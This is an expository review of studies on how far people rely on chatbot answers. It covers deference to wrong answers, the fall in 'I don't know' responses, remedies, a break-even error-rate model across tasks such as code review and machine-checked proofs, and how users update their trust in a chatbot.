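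| Time limit, 485 people: no limit | 75% | 20% | 47%, 52% |
| Time limit: 30 seconds per puzzle | 72% | 33% | 33%, 39% |
| Rewards, 450 people: none | 80% | 12% | 42%, 50% |
| Rewards: pay and feedback | 58% | 8% | 64%, 63% |

The figure of about 80% comes from the laboratory experiment. The 73% in the same paper combines all three experiments, including people who received pay and feedback, so it covers quite different conditions.

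Neither number measures only deference, because some people who accepted a wrong answer would have given it anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people already find tempting, and in the laboratory, people without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The change in accuracy is a better sign of the chatbot's influence. Accuracy was 46% without the chatbot, rose to 71% when the chatbot was right, and fell to about 32% when it was wrong, even though the 32% includes puzzles on which people never opened it.

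People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it. Their confidence did not fall reliably when they happened by chance to receive more wrong answers, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which answers were wrong.

A 30-second limit made people less accurate. It barely changed how often they accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot, but it made them less able to find the right answer when they rejected the wrong one. In the pooled analysis, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's error and found the right answer in 6% of cases, compared with about 18% without time pressure. Some of the answers in that row of the table that didn't follow the chatbot may come from people who ran out of time, because Shaw and Nave counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer.

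Pay and feedback together had the largest effect. People in that group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers than the control group did. So they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which matters because outside the laboratory many users have a reason to be accurate but few learn within seconds whether an answer was right.

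### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right and doesn't want to check it can still decline to use it. Chatbots seem to make that much less likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

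People did so for 17% to 44% of the questions without a chatbot, depending on the experiment, and for 1% to 8% with one. It made little difference whether they had to ask for the chatbot's answer or saw it automatically, as they would above a page of search results.

People with the chatbot answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the conditions without money at stake, people were correct 27.5% of the time without the chatbot and 9.2% with it. Some of them must have given up a right answer, or one they could have worked out, for the chatbot's wrong one. In the experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it.

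Marcoccia and colleagues then penalized errors. People gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so it made sense to answer only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. They asked for the chatbot's advice less often. In one experiment, they asked for it on an average of 4.5 questions out of six, down from 5.3. Among people with the chatbot in that experiment, the share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8%. On those figures, they still lost about 6 cents per question, while people without the chatbot lost about half a cent.

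Marcoccia and colleagues expected the chatbot to weaken the effect of money on how often people answered "I don't know". Instead, small payments made people slightly more likely to give that answer, by similar amounts with and without the chatbot, and most of the gap between the two groups remained.

The researchers deliberately used a chatbot that was wrong almost every time, to separate the effect of having an answer from the benefit of having a good one. They asked about details that people rarely write about online, and used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that nearly always invented them. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but often got the others right. The 9.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how people fare with a typical chatbot.

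### Behaviour that goes with overreliance

These experiments detect overreliance only after the fact, by comparing a finished answer with the truth. A user's behaviour might give an earlier sign. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured how far the errors affected each person's work. Five patterns went with high or low overreliance:

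- **Copying.** In trip planning, the heaviest reliers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text alone. Light reliers pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
- **Reading the task.** Light reliers tended to read the instructions or the article closely at the start, and some described forming an idea of the answer before they turned to the chatbot.
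- **Going back to the chatbot.** When ranking equipment, heavy reliers returned to its list for each item. Light reliers read its answer, then did the ranking themselves.
- **Editing.** Heavy reliers moved quickly between prominent parts of the page and transferred large blocks of text, while light reliers changed individual words and sentences.
- **Asking the chatbot about a doubt.** Some heavy reliers paused over an answer, questioned the chatbot about it and then accepted what it had said.

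In the last pattern, users suspected an error but checked it by asking the chatbot that had made it. One wrote of a disagreement with the chatbot that "it convinced me". The researchers had told the chatbot to defend the planted errors, so this check caught almost none of them. Outside the laboratory, chatbots sometimes back down when challenged, but the user then has to work out whether the first answer or the second is right.

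The patterns are still rough as a warning system. The one about doubts involved nine people, and each task had a 15-minute limit that rewarded speed. Liu and colleagues point out that copying quickly can be a sensible way to manage time. A person who pastes whole paragraphs from a chatbot that is nearly always right would produce the same clicks as a careless person.

### Remedies and their side effects

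The easiest way to stop people from accepting wrong answers is to make them accept fewer answers overall, but then they also reject more right ones. A remedy is therefore worth judging by its effect on both overreliance and underreliance.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies on 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a disclaimer urging them to verify it, with the words the model was least certain of highlighted, or as guidance without the final answer.

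The remedies reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better between the advice and their own judgment, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting changed reliance least and made people like the advice less. Withholding the answer helped people stick to their own judgment when they should have, on both tasks, but made them considerably slower. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

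Highlighting worked much better in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). People had to choose the vehicle with more cargo space for its length, using either a conventional search engine or GPT-3.5, a now old language model. Those using the model decided faster and, when it was right, about as accurately as those using the search engine. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much. For one vehicle, it tended to give the cargo space with the seats up when the task called for the seats down. In a second experiment, colour-coding doubtful information in the model's answers helped people spot errors substantially more often and make more accurate decisions. Most other measures did not change.

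The two highlighting results probably differ because only some highlighted passages contain something a reader can look up. A buyer who sees a doubtful cargo figure highlighted can look it up, so the colour shows where to check and reduces the effort needed. A word highlighted in a logical argument, or in an estimate of beans in a jar, gives the reader nothing to look up. This is a conjecture, since the two experiments also used different models and presented the highlighting differently.

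The table sets these results beside the remedies from the other experiments.

| Remedy | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance, and other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Reduced | Better choices on logic questions only |
| Highlighted words (Bo and colleagues) | Smallest effect of the three | People liked the advice less |
| Withheld answer (Bo and colleagues) | Reduced | People lost some useful advice and took longer |
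| Colour-coded facts (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Reduced | Accuracy rose overall; no slowdown |
| Fact-check button (Liao and Sundar) | False claims lost credibility among those who clicked | Unknown, as every answer was false |
| Search beside the chat (Yazan and colleagues) | Persisted | Persisted |
| Pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Fell from 80% to 58% | Fell from 12% to 8% |

Everyone in Yazan and colleagues' experiment had the search button, so the result shows that search does not eliminate either problem, though it may still reduce them. The remedies that most clearly helped with both right and wrong answers gave people information about particular answers. One showed doubtful figures in colour, and another gave a verdict after each puzzle. The list of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment also gave this kind of information and helped with both right and wrong answers.

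### When accepting without checking is reasonable

Accepting a wrong answer is often not a failure of judgment, although much of this research treats it as one. A person who follows the checking rule with the chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time accepts everything, including all ten errors in 1,000 answers. Their overreliance is therefore 100%, even though no amount of checking would have been worth the effort.

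Seeing advice early can save time with little loss of accuracy. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports limited evidence that people who saw an AI system's advice before deciding were quicker, and followed more wrong advice, than people who saw it afterwards. When nobody was under time pressure, the groups with AI advice were about equally accurate, presumably because the quicker group also followed more of the right advice.

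Shaw and Nave's results support the same reply, although they call the behaviour "cognitive surrender". Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people did better with it than without it in four of the five conditions. If people in the laboratory had kept behaving as they did, access to the chatbot would have raised their accuracy as long as the chatbot was wrong less than about 64% of the time. That break-even point applies to puzzles that most people get wrong unaided, and it is far lower for other tasks.

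The exception is the group that received pay and feedback. They could see how often the chatbot misled them, solved 64% of puzzles without it, and did not benefit from having it, yet they accepted 58% of its wrong answers. Of these findings, this comes closest to showing that people relied on a chatbot more than their own evidence justified. It is not conclusive, because the 64% comes from one puzzle per person, and seven puzzles gave them little time to learn whether to trust the chatbot or themselves.

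Marcoccia and colleagues agree that following AI advice is usually rational, so they chose a chatbot whose advice was nearly always wrong. They argue that the decline in "I don't know" answers therefore can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could know, and the participants never saw the model's name and used it for only six questions. Someone used to chatbots that are right about most things would expect this one to be right too, and the average confidence of 76 out of 100 is roughly what people would report if they expected it to be right three times in four. In the conditions without money, a wrong answer also carried no penalty, so L was close to zero and, under the rule, checking was worth no effort.

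Marcoccia and colleagues' better evidence comes from when errors cost money. People became more accurate with the same advice, which means they had some ability to recognise bad answers and had not been using it. The experiments show that people say "I don't know" less often when an answer is available, and that modest stakes only partly reverse this. The experiments can't show how much of the remaining deference was unreasonable, because the chatbot's error rate never varied. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the chatbot is usually right.

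## Which tasks tolerate errors

The rule for when to check assumes that someone intends to use the answer. People do better on some tasks without a chatbot, however carefully they check its answers, but on other tasks a chatbot is worth asking even if it is usually wrong. A task's *error tolerance* is the highest error rate at which using a chatbot still does more good than harm.

### The break-even error rate

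Let B be the benefit of using a right answer, compared with doing the task without the chatbot, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. As before, p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q the catch rate of the check and c its cost. The average value of using an answer is then

(1 − p)B − p(1 − q)L − c.

Right answers bring in B, errors that get past the check cost L, and the user pays c every time. An error that the check catches brings neither benefit nor loss. Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even error rate, which is the task's error tolerance:

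p* = (B − c) / (B + (1 − q)L).

Suppose a right answer is worth $5 and an error costs $500. Without a check, using the chatbot breaks even at an error rate of 5/505, or about 1%. A $1 check that catches 95% of errors raises the break-even rate to 4/30, or about 13%. This result depends heavily on the share of errors the check catches.

| Check | Error tolerance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| $1, catches 20% | 1.0% |
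| $1, catches 50% | 1.6% |
| $1, catches 80% | 3.8% |
| $1, catches 95% | 13% |
| $1, catches 99% | 40% |
| $1, catches everything | 80% |

A check that catches a fifth of errors doesn't raise the error rate a user can tolerate, because it saves barely enough to justify doing it. Most of the gain comes near the top of the range, where catching 99% of errors instead of 95% triples the tolerable rate. With the 95% check, the user should accept answers unchecked if fewer than about 0.2% are wrong, check them if the error rate is between 0.2% and 13%, and not use the chatbot if it is higher.

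These averages suit someone who asks many similar questions. They are a poor guide when a single error could bankrupt or kill someone, because no number of $5 gains makes up for that. The formula also leaves out false alarms and the time needed to replace an answer that failed the check.

### Four properties of a task

How well a task tolerates chatbot errors depends on four properties, and a task can have any one of them without the others. People often describe a task as "low-stakes" or "easy to verify", but neither description alone is enough to determine whether a chatbot is safe to use for it.

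How easy an answer is to check depends on both the effort a check takes and the share of errors it catches. This is different from how soon an error becomes apparent. A student can check a quotation in a minute, but a wrong one may stay in an essay indefinitely without causing trouble. A wrong baking time is hard to check without baking the cake, but the error becomes apparent within the hour. The formula has no separate term for this delay, but a late discovery usually makes L larger, and users who never notice errors have no way to estimate p.

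L should include the cost of repairing an error and any damage that remains afterwards, so it reflects both the size of the loss and whether anyone can reverse it. Losing a pub quiz is irreversible but trivial. A payment to the wrong account may be large, but the bank can sometimes recover it.

When a task has many acceptable answers, fewer of a chatbot's possible answers count as errors. But those errors can still do harm. For example, engineers can design a safe bridge in many ways, but an unsafe design can kill people.

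The table places five tasks by these properties. The entries are judgments, and particular circumstances could change any of them.

| Task | Cost of a check | When a mistake shows | Loss | Single right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming names | Seconds for taste, longer for trademarks | At once, or after the sign is up | Tiny until someone uses the name | No |
| Code with tests | Seconds, once the tests exist | At once if a test covers it | Often reversible before release | Many programs work, but each must meet the same requirements |
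| Summary of an unread document | Nearly as much as reading it | Perhaps never | Depends on the decision it feeds | Many good summaries, but each claim is in the document or not |
| Legal research | A minute to hours | When an opponent or judge looks | Large, partly reversible | For whether a case exists, yes; for how to argue, no |
| Medicine dose | Minutes, with the leaflet | Hours or days, or never | Possibly permanent | A narrow safe range |

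Someone naming a café can ask a chatbot for fifty names and reject forty-nine. Each bad name takes only a second to read, so this task tolerates an error rate close to 100%. An error in the name the owner keeps is more serious. If a café in the next town already has that name, the list won't show it, and the owner may find out from a lawyer's letter. Tolerance therefore depends on how someone uses an answer as well as on the kind of question.

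A summary is useful because it saves the time of reading the document, but a full check uses up that time. In the formula, c rises to equal B, so the tolerance with a full check falls to zero. Checking a few claims against the original takes less time but won't reveal what the summary left out. An unchecked summary still makes sense for deciding whether to read something, because a mistake there does little harm.

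Some errors in legal research take much longer to check for than others. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a cited case exists, but has to read it properly to know whether it supports the argument. The lawyer has to do the research again to find out whether the chatbot overlooked a better case.

A medicine dose is easy to check, but the task tolerates few errors because the loss from a wrong answer is large. With L at $100,000 and the other figures unchanged, the tolerance is about 1 error in 20,000 answers without a check and 1 in 1,250 with the 95% check. The leaflet also states the dose, so someone who has it at hand gains very little from asking the chatbot.

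### Software and the cost of review

Software development seems to tolerate errors well because automatic tests run in seconds, colleagues review changes before they take effect, and developers can undo a change that goes wrong. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to those checks when AI makes code much easier to write. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year.

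Active developers opened an average of about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. In He and colleagues' main estimate, a developer's own use of AI raised output by about 50%. The rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused. Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company moved much of the checking to software.

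| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. In the two weeks after a developer's AI-written change was merged, that developer was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because a lot of obviously broken code would have forced developers to undo more of it.

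A stable revert rate does not show that the share of faulty code stayed the same. Developers can revert only faults that they detect, so the share of changes they revert is roughly

p × (1 − q) × d,

where p is the share of changes with a fault, q the share of those faults that review stops, and d the share of the remaining faults that someone later finds and undoes. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty. If review stops 60% of the faults and developers undo half of the rest, they revert 1% of changes and another 1% leave a fault in place. If review stops only 40% and developers undo a third of the rest, they still revert 1%, but 2% now leave a fault in place. Both q and d could plausibly fall when fewer people read the code, though the study doesn't show that either did. The same flat rate would also appear if the automated reviewers were as good as the people they replaced.

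He et al. point out that reverts don't capture defects, service failures or code that becomes harder to maintain. They also found that pull requests labelled as AI-written were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier work. This can't show that developers undo AI-written changes less often.

Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, in 224 organizations with AI projects, colleagues typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Automated review still leaves some work for people. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code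 Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid.

Code that takes little effort to write is worth less if the human work that follows still takes a lot. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this with records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Adopting successive AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

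Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by a low *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25 between the code arriving at each stage and the human effort spent there. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, a stage's output is

(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code and H the human effort. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

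The human effort in Demirer and colleagues' study includes deciding what to build, launching it and checking for errors, so the study doesn't isolate how much effort goes into checking. It also doesn't measure faults directly. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but their total use in the first three months did not. The researchers can't tell whether many of the new apps are poor or users need time to find them.

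### Mathematics and machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

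OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers (0.4%) within a day, but the share withdrawn is not the share with errors. OpenAI also revised another 14 manuscripts, with changes that ranged from repairing proofs to fixing an outdated citation, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). On the other hand, a single mistake accounts for all three withdrawals. The 0.4% is an even weaker measure of how often the model fails, because OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and published only a selection of the results.

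Mathematicians can tolerate a very high failure rate when a computer checks the proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was releasing many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. If a check catches every false proof, then by the $5 and $1 figures a model could fail 80% of the time and still be worth running.

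Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement written in the code, but someone still has to check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but is false because it allows zeros, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as well formed, though it would reject any attempt to prove it. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of it.

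The same post reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one case, the paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so the Lean check doesn't establish the conjecture. A reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the check covers more than it does.

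The resources needed to check an answer also vary. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For ordinary papers, the resources needed are falling fast. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

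### Hard problems with weak checks

Most difficult questions have no automatic checker like Lean. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) argue that as people use AI more, the hard part of solving a problem becomes checking the solution. They surveyed students and staff at a German technical university in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Some people left between waves and others joined.

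The share of participants who used AI for difficult problems rose from 52% in the first wave to 74% in the third, while the share who felt able to check solutions to such problems rose from 86% to 91% and then fell to 68%. The hardest of the four mathematical tasks they worked on asked for the most profitable plan under a set of constraints. In the last wave, 48% got it right. Yet 94% of those who rated the AI's answer to it believed it was correct.

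The 94% and 48% figures are hard to compare because only people who had used ChatGPT were asked whether they thought its solution was correct, whereas the accuracy figure appears to cover everyone who submitted an answer. The fall in confidence also involves few people, since 68% is about 15 out of 22. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests and did not measure how many errors participants could catch. Confidence could also have fallen because participants had become more realistic about their abilities.

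If the pattern is real, difficulty can raise p and lower q at the same time. With the earlier figures, a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 50% cuts the tolerance from 13% to 1.6%, just as the chatbot starts to make more mistakes. Some hard problems are exceptions because their solutions are much easier to check than to find. The profit task is only partly an exception. Anyone can check that a proposed plan respects the constraints, but showing that no better plan exists takes a separate argument.

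### Code that passes its tests and fails later

Suppose a chatbot writes a function that counts the days between two dates. The function mishandles 29 February but passes every test, because none of the tests includes that date. The tests catch nearly every fault in the cases they cover and almost none elsewhere, so a single catch rate for both would be misleading. If the chatbot also wrote the tests, it may have overlooked 29 February in both the function and the tests.

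Late failures also tend to be expensive, because other code and stored records by then depend on the wrong result. If the tests catch 95% of faults but each of the others costs $10,000 instead of $500, the tolerance falls from 13% to 0.8%, which is lower than that of the original $500 task with no check. Code with tests therefore tolerates errors only to the extent that the faults the tests miss are rare or cheap.

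Data from He and colleagues come closest to testing this, but the researchers looked for bug fixes for at most 14 days after each change, and a leap-year fault can take years to appear. After allowing for differences between developers, they estimate that bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for new features and 1.8 for pull requests overall. The larger increase in bug fixes could be an early sign of trouble, but the researchers had no records of what the fixes were for. Developers may have been clearing old faults, repairing new AI-written ones, or both.

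### Small errors that add up

The formula values each answer separately, which works only if the losses add up. A report with 100 facts, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. If a client would reject the whole report over one wrong fact, the loss should be calculated for the report as a whole. To keep the report's chance of containing any error to 1%, each fact would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000.

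The direction of the errors matters too. If a chatbot rounds 10,000 invoices and each is off by a cent, random errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical total error of about $1. If it always rounds up, the total error is $100. Someone checking a single invoice would see a one-cent error in both cases and reasonably ignore it, so only a check on the total reveals the problem.

Other small errors make later work harder. One clumsy function in a program does little harm, but a thousand of them can make every future change slower and riskier, even though no single one is worth fixing. He and colleagues suggest that less thorough human review could let such problems build up unnoticed, but they did not measure them. To judge how well such a task tolerates errors, a company has to apply the formula to the whole program, including the cost of maintaining it, because a count of faulty changes leaves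 that cost out.

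## How people learn how far to trust a chatbot

To judge whether a chatbot is accurate enough for a task, a user needs some idea of how often it is wrong. Most people rely on an impression formed from the answers they have seen and the machines they have used before, rather than keeping a tally, and that impression can stay wrong for a long time.

### Relying on an adviser one doesn't trust

People usually rely more on a chatbot's answers when they trust it more. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* that people were more likely to let an AI system answer for them if they expected it to be right, and less likely if they felt sure of themselves.

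In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students often relied on a chatbot despite having little trust in it. They discussed science and logic questions with a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and they learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, they still switched to the chatbot's answer 61% of the time. Afterwards, they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

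The students' behaviour may have been reasonable. The fifth question was one that each student felt very unsure about, and this time the chatbot was right in about half the cases. Their own answer would have been close to a guess, and they may have trusted it even less than they trusted the chatbot. But each question had only two possible answers, so any student who had really concluded that the chatbot was always wrong should have picked the other answer.

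People also sometimes trust a chatbot without using it. A chemist, for example, may trust a chatbot on chemistry but never ask it chemistry questions, because she can answer them faster herself. A survey of trust therefore can't show how many wrong answers people go on to use.

### Where trust starts

People differ in how much they expect of a machine before they have seen it work. Biswas and colleagues asked 240 adults in the United States how far they trusted automation in general. For each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, people's estimates of the AI system's accuracy before a task began were, on average, 8 points higher out of 100. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy also expected the system to be more accurate.

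By contrast, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and found that those who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less than the others did (3.06 against 3.35 out of 5). Frequent users trusted it more than infrequent users (3.43 against 2.85), though people who already trust ChatGPT also have more reason to use it often. Its reputation made no significant difference, but most of these students already knew ChatGPT fairly well, and reputation may matter more to newcomers.

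Early research on trust in machines dealt with aviation, driving and medical decisions, and found that both too much trust and too little were dangerous. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen a program make a few errors avoid it even when it does better than the alternative. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people readily follow a program's advice, sometimes too readily. The same person could show both tendencies, expecting a great deal from a machine at first and then reacting strongly when it fails. Biswas and colleagues cite a study in which one program's poor performance also made people less willing to use unrelated programs.

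People's trust in chatbots starts high. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, people discussed questions with either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another person. When they disagreed with their adviser on the first question, they switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to the other person's 50% of the time. Nobody had told them whether their adviser was a person or a machine, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged it to be a machine. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as a person's and contained more mathematics, so the 83% reflects good arguments as well as trust.

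### A benchmark for learning from experience

Suppose a user starts with the belief p₀ that an answer will be right, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen S answers. After c right and f wrong answers, their belief in the chatbot's reliability should be

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

With p₀ = 0.9 and S = 10, the user starts as though nine of ten earlier answers had been right. One failure lowers the belief to nine out of eleven, or 0.82, and three in a row lower it to nine out of thirteen, or 0.69. One right answer raises the belief only to 0.91, because the user expected a right answer.

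The weight S matters as much as the starting belief. The table shows what three users should believe if they all start at 0.9.

| Weight S | After one failure | After three failures | After ten answers, six of them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

All three users are reasoning correctly. The user with S = 100 would be sensible if the belief came from long experience, but stubborn if it came from an advertisement.

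Researchers can work out S by asking a person how accurate they would think the chatbot is if its next answer turned out right, and how accurate if it turned out wrong. Under the formula, the two estimates differ by exactly 1 / (S + 1), so someone who answers 91% and 82% has an S of about 10.

The formula assumes that the chatbot's error rate is constant, that all questions are alike, and that the user finds out whether each answer was right.

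### Beliefs that seem not to move

Biswas and colleagues gave people this information after every answer in their experiment. The 240 participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten problems of each kind. They could solve each problem themselves or leave it to an AI system, which the researchers had scripted to be right on 30% of the grammar problems, 60% of the trips and 90% of the pictures. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the system would get the next one right.

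Their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula requires. At that rate, one failure would lower a belief of 0.9 to about 0.86 instead of 0.82. On average, people underreacted to what they saw, whereas algorithm aversion would have made them overreact to failures.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, the same researchers (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) went back to all 7,200 estimates and found that the average had combined two different kinds of response. People left 67.3% of their estimates unchanged after feedback. When they did change an estimate, they moved it about 95% as far as the formula requires.

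Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people ignored two thirds of the evidence, because someone's belief may change even when the belief they report doesn't. The change may have been too slight for them to bother moving the slider, or they may have been rounding or tired.

Rounding could hide small changes in a user's estimate. A user who follows the benchmark formula exactly, with p₀ = 0.9 and S = 10, but rounds to the nearest five points would still report 90% after three right answers in a row. If the first answer were wrong, the same user would report 80%, rounded from 82%. This fits the finding that people were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. Rounding also makes the 95% figure hard to interpret, because the figure leaves out small changes that people didn't report.

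However, people who never changed an estimate in 30 problems were off by about 30 points on average by the end of a task, compared with 21 for everyone else. Both groups had started about equally far from the truth and had seen equally surprising results.

### Advisers who were always, sometimes or never right

Biswas and colleagues always told participants the correct answer, so they could not test what happens when people aren't told. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Each person first answered 30 two-choice questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

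The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. Depending on the condition, it defended the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. It agreed with the person's original answer on two of those questions and disagreed on the other two. On the fifth question it always disagreed, and the researchers mainly measured whether the person switched to its answer.

- **Experiment 1** had 123 students, who learned the right answer after each conversation. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the fifth question was one they were very unsure about.
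- **Experiment 2** repeated this with 128 students who never learned the right answers.
- **Experiment 3** assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. For some of them, a one-line hint naming an answer replaced the conversation. The fifth question was the one they were most confidently right about, so the adviser had to talk them out of a correct answer.
- **Experiment 4** compared GPT-5 with human advisers. All 263 people who received advice also got feedback, and the fifth question was one they had answered confidently, whether rightly or wrongly.

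| Share who switched on the fifth question | Adviser always right before | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
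| 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

People who got feedback followed a chatbot much more often if it had been right before, but its record made no detectable difference to people who got no feedback. The third experiment is the best evidence for this, because the first two took place at different times and might have attracted different students. In the third experiment's no-feedback group, people followed the chatbot that had always been wrong slightly more often than the one that had always been right, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

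The one-line hints produced a similar pattern at a lower level. People can evidently learn whether a source is reliable without a conversation, but they need to find out whether it was right. A good record hardly helped the human advisers, perhaps because they often explained the right answer badly. When assigned a true position, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

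Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust chatbots from the start and lose that trust when they see errors, rather than building it up gradually. Their evidence for the loss is clear, but their evidence against any gain is weaker. In the fourth experiment, the rate at which people switched to the always-right chatbot's answer rose from 83% on the first question to 90% on the last, not a significant change. But this comparison understated the rise, because most of the chatbot's first answers were "true" and only half of its last ones were. A comparison that allowed for this showed a rise from 74% to 90%.

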